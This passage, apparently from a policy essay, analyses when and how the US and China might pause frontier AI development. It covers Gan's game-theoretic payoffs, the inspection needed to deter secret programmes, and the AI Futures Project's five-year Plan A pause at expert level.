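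Agreeing on a trigger in advance would save much of the time needed to start a pause. IFP's danger thresholds for automated research are one way to set such a trigger. People who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what to do if it reaches a given level. But Gan's index rises so quickly near the end that a useful threshold would have to be low enough to cause some false alarms.

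### Whether an early pause helps a later one

Pausing sooner would avoid most of these problems, and might make a second pause easier. Governments would already have inspectors, legal powers and some experience. People who support a pause in principle but think it impossible would have seen one happen. The AI Futures Project gives similar reasons for slowing down early.

Others, including Bostrom, worry instead that an early pause would produce no visible benefit, and that companies could then cite it to argue against the next one. An early pause might also let rivals catch up, leaving less time for a halt when one was needed.

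The COVID-19 pandemic offers evidence for both sides. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, but lockdowns lost popularity after the first one, and a government might find it harder to impose them again. A pause on AI research would disrupt ordinary life far less than a lockdown, so the public would probably be more patient with it than the comparison suggests. The pandemic offers little evidence about how the AI companies would react, and they would bear most of the cost.

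Trials are an easier way to gain experience. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with its rule on published safety research, set at 5–20% of compute. Failing that, the government could at least test methods for checking how companies use their chips, without yet enforcing any limit.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could pause alone for about a year before China caught up. A pause agreed by both countries could last longer. In Gan's model, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 2.3% if that pause lasts 36 months. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches top-expert-dominating AI. If the slower country's takeoff instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe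 with a 24-month mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%.

Each country might cheat on a pause even though all have much to gain from it. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it could be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes alone and 10% if neither does. Winning the race may not be worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk. But a government will reason this way only if it believes in the danger.

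Gan assumes the harsher case, a prisoner's dilemma. He gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4, which the countries split equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country's payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way.

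| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

If one country advancing alone carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe, instead of 20%, even undetected cheating would have a payoff below 2.5. The game would then be Carlsmith's stag hunt, and neither country would need inspectors to deter the other.

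With Gan's numbers, a country that cheats on the pause by running a secret programme gets a payoff of 3.2 if inspectors don't find it in time. If they do, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as for keeping the pause.

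"In time" means before the follower overtakes the halted leader. A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to do this, so inspection can be fairly light. But compute keeps growing, so a programme that starts later can use more of it. The time needed falls to 8.6 months for a programme started after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's AI has improved in the meantime. By month 24, inspectors have to work about twice as hard for the same 32%.

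That eventually makes inspection too burdensome. Enough inspection lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start and by 1.80 at month 24. Before inspection is subtracted, cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The reduction reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, and after that both countries would rather race than accept enough inspection.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
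|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never |

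Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperating more attractive and cheating less so. The 36-month length of the pause limits the figure for cheaper inspection, because after month 31.8 the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

Deterring a country from cheating is much easier than stopping one that cheats anyway. If the chance of discovery in time is 32%, a country that cheats succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they would be willing to pay at the start, a secret programme would escape timely discovery about 51% of the time. A government that thinks its rival is reckless or unaware of the danger would want a much higher chance of catching it in time.

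The exact dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration. With the much higher risks from his takeoff scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would not restart development even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. The decline is more robust because it results from growing compute. Limiting chip production would directly slow the decline.

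In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, a leader can wait until late in takeoff to pause without losing much of its window. The follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, so the window starts at most about two months shorter than if the leader had halted at Automated Coder. Catch-up time falls much further during a long pause than during the race before it.

### A five-year pause at expert level

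*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, describes a late, long pause. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI improve under supervision until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then hold it there until 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

Sixty months is more than three times as long as Gan's agreement lasts in his main example, and nearly twice as long as it lasts with half-price inspection. Plan A also removes the leader's head start, because it makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up. When rivals start level, a secret programme is ahead from its first day, so how long the agreement lasts depends on how long the programme needs to gain a decisive lead. Gan's agreement lasts until month 12.4 if that lead takes as much progress as the first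 12 months of full-speed takeoff, and until month 22.8 if it takes as much as the whole 18 months.

But Gan assumes the cheat can use all the compute that it would normally spend on research, which inspectors would be unlikely to miss. Supporters of Plan A estimate that about 99% of the relevant chips are in large data centres that countries could declare. Suppose a country hid 1% of its chips and used all of them for secret research. Those chips would provide 2% of its normal research compute and, under Gan's square-root rule, about 14% of its normal research speed. The same formula then gives 46 to 57 months instead of 12.4 to 22.8.

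Compute also grows more slowly in *AI 2040* than in Gan's example. Forethought calculates that a 100-fold increase between 2033 and 2040 means doubling about once a year instead of every six months. With both changes, even the shorter estimate rises to about eight years. A five-year pause would then be worthwhile as long as neither country could hide more than about 8% of its chips.

This check is rough because Gan's formula describes a pause at Automated Coder. At expert level, a small secret programme might do a lot of harm before it had a decisive lead in Gan's sense. Plan A still looks much more feasible than directly comparing 60 months with 18.9 suggests, if inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

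A much more efficient algorithm would undermine a late pause. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued over what would happen if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One wanted to restrict the spread of new AI knowledge and put Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could run superintelligent AI in secret. Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, but a breakthrough could still make its five-year pause fail quickly. In the same discussion, the project acknowledged that a much longer shutdown, which it calls Plan S, might be better.

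The politics are at least as uncertain. The project estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Axios' *First look* lists obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios that it is still worth recommending the right policy to people who will probably not listen.

### Pause now, pause later or slow down

In early August 2026, the AI Futures Project's team disagreed about whether to start slowing AI development aggressively at once. Some members thought it would clearly help, and others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. By December, after the November forecasts had moved the team's expected dates earlier, Lifland said the project favored pausing AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations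 failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

This plan does not require anyone to recognise Automated Coder when it arrives, and it leaves time to build an inspection system. But it uses up part of the US lead before negotiators know whether China will agree. Scher and colleagues also want to stop before dangerous systems exist. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep today's safe applications available.

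People who prefer to pause late by agreement accept more danger in exchange for better AI to work with. Plan A is a relatively cautious version, because its inspectors and limits on development are in place years before the pause at expert level. A plan to race until the last moment and then negotiate would be much harder to carry out, because governments would have only weeks to settle arrangements that they would have six years to practise under Plan A.

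Amodei would slow AI development without stopping it. In his November essay he argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His proposed law would add risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period before new models could help with research. These rules would be easier to introduce than any of the pauses because they need no agreement with China.

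Rules that slow US AI research late in takeoff may work badly if China keeps racing. Gan simulates a rule that makes the US do its research with an older model. The rule lowers the risk from the US's own AI but raises the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 80% to 87%. A monthly limit on risk raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the US most near the end of takeoff, when China can get close and run very dangerous models with less safety research behind them. A 12-month US pause with extra safety research lowers the chance to 29%, because it comes at the start.

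That 29% assumes that once the leader reaches top-expert-dominating AI, the follower stops being a danger too. If that is wrong, the same pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a full-speed race. Pausing alone then achieves little unless the follower also becomes safer. In Gan's model, the 94% would fall to 62% if the follower did as much safety research as a leader does at full speed. It would fall to 47% if the follower kept its usual safety programme but also adopted half of what the leader learned. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research with its rival.
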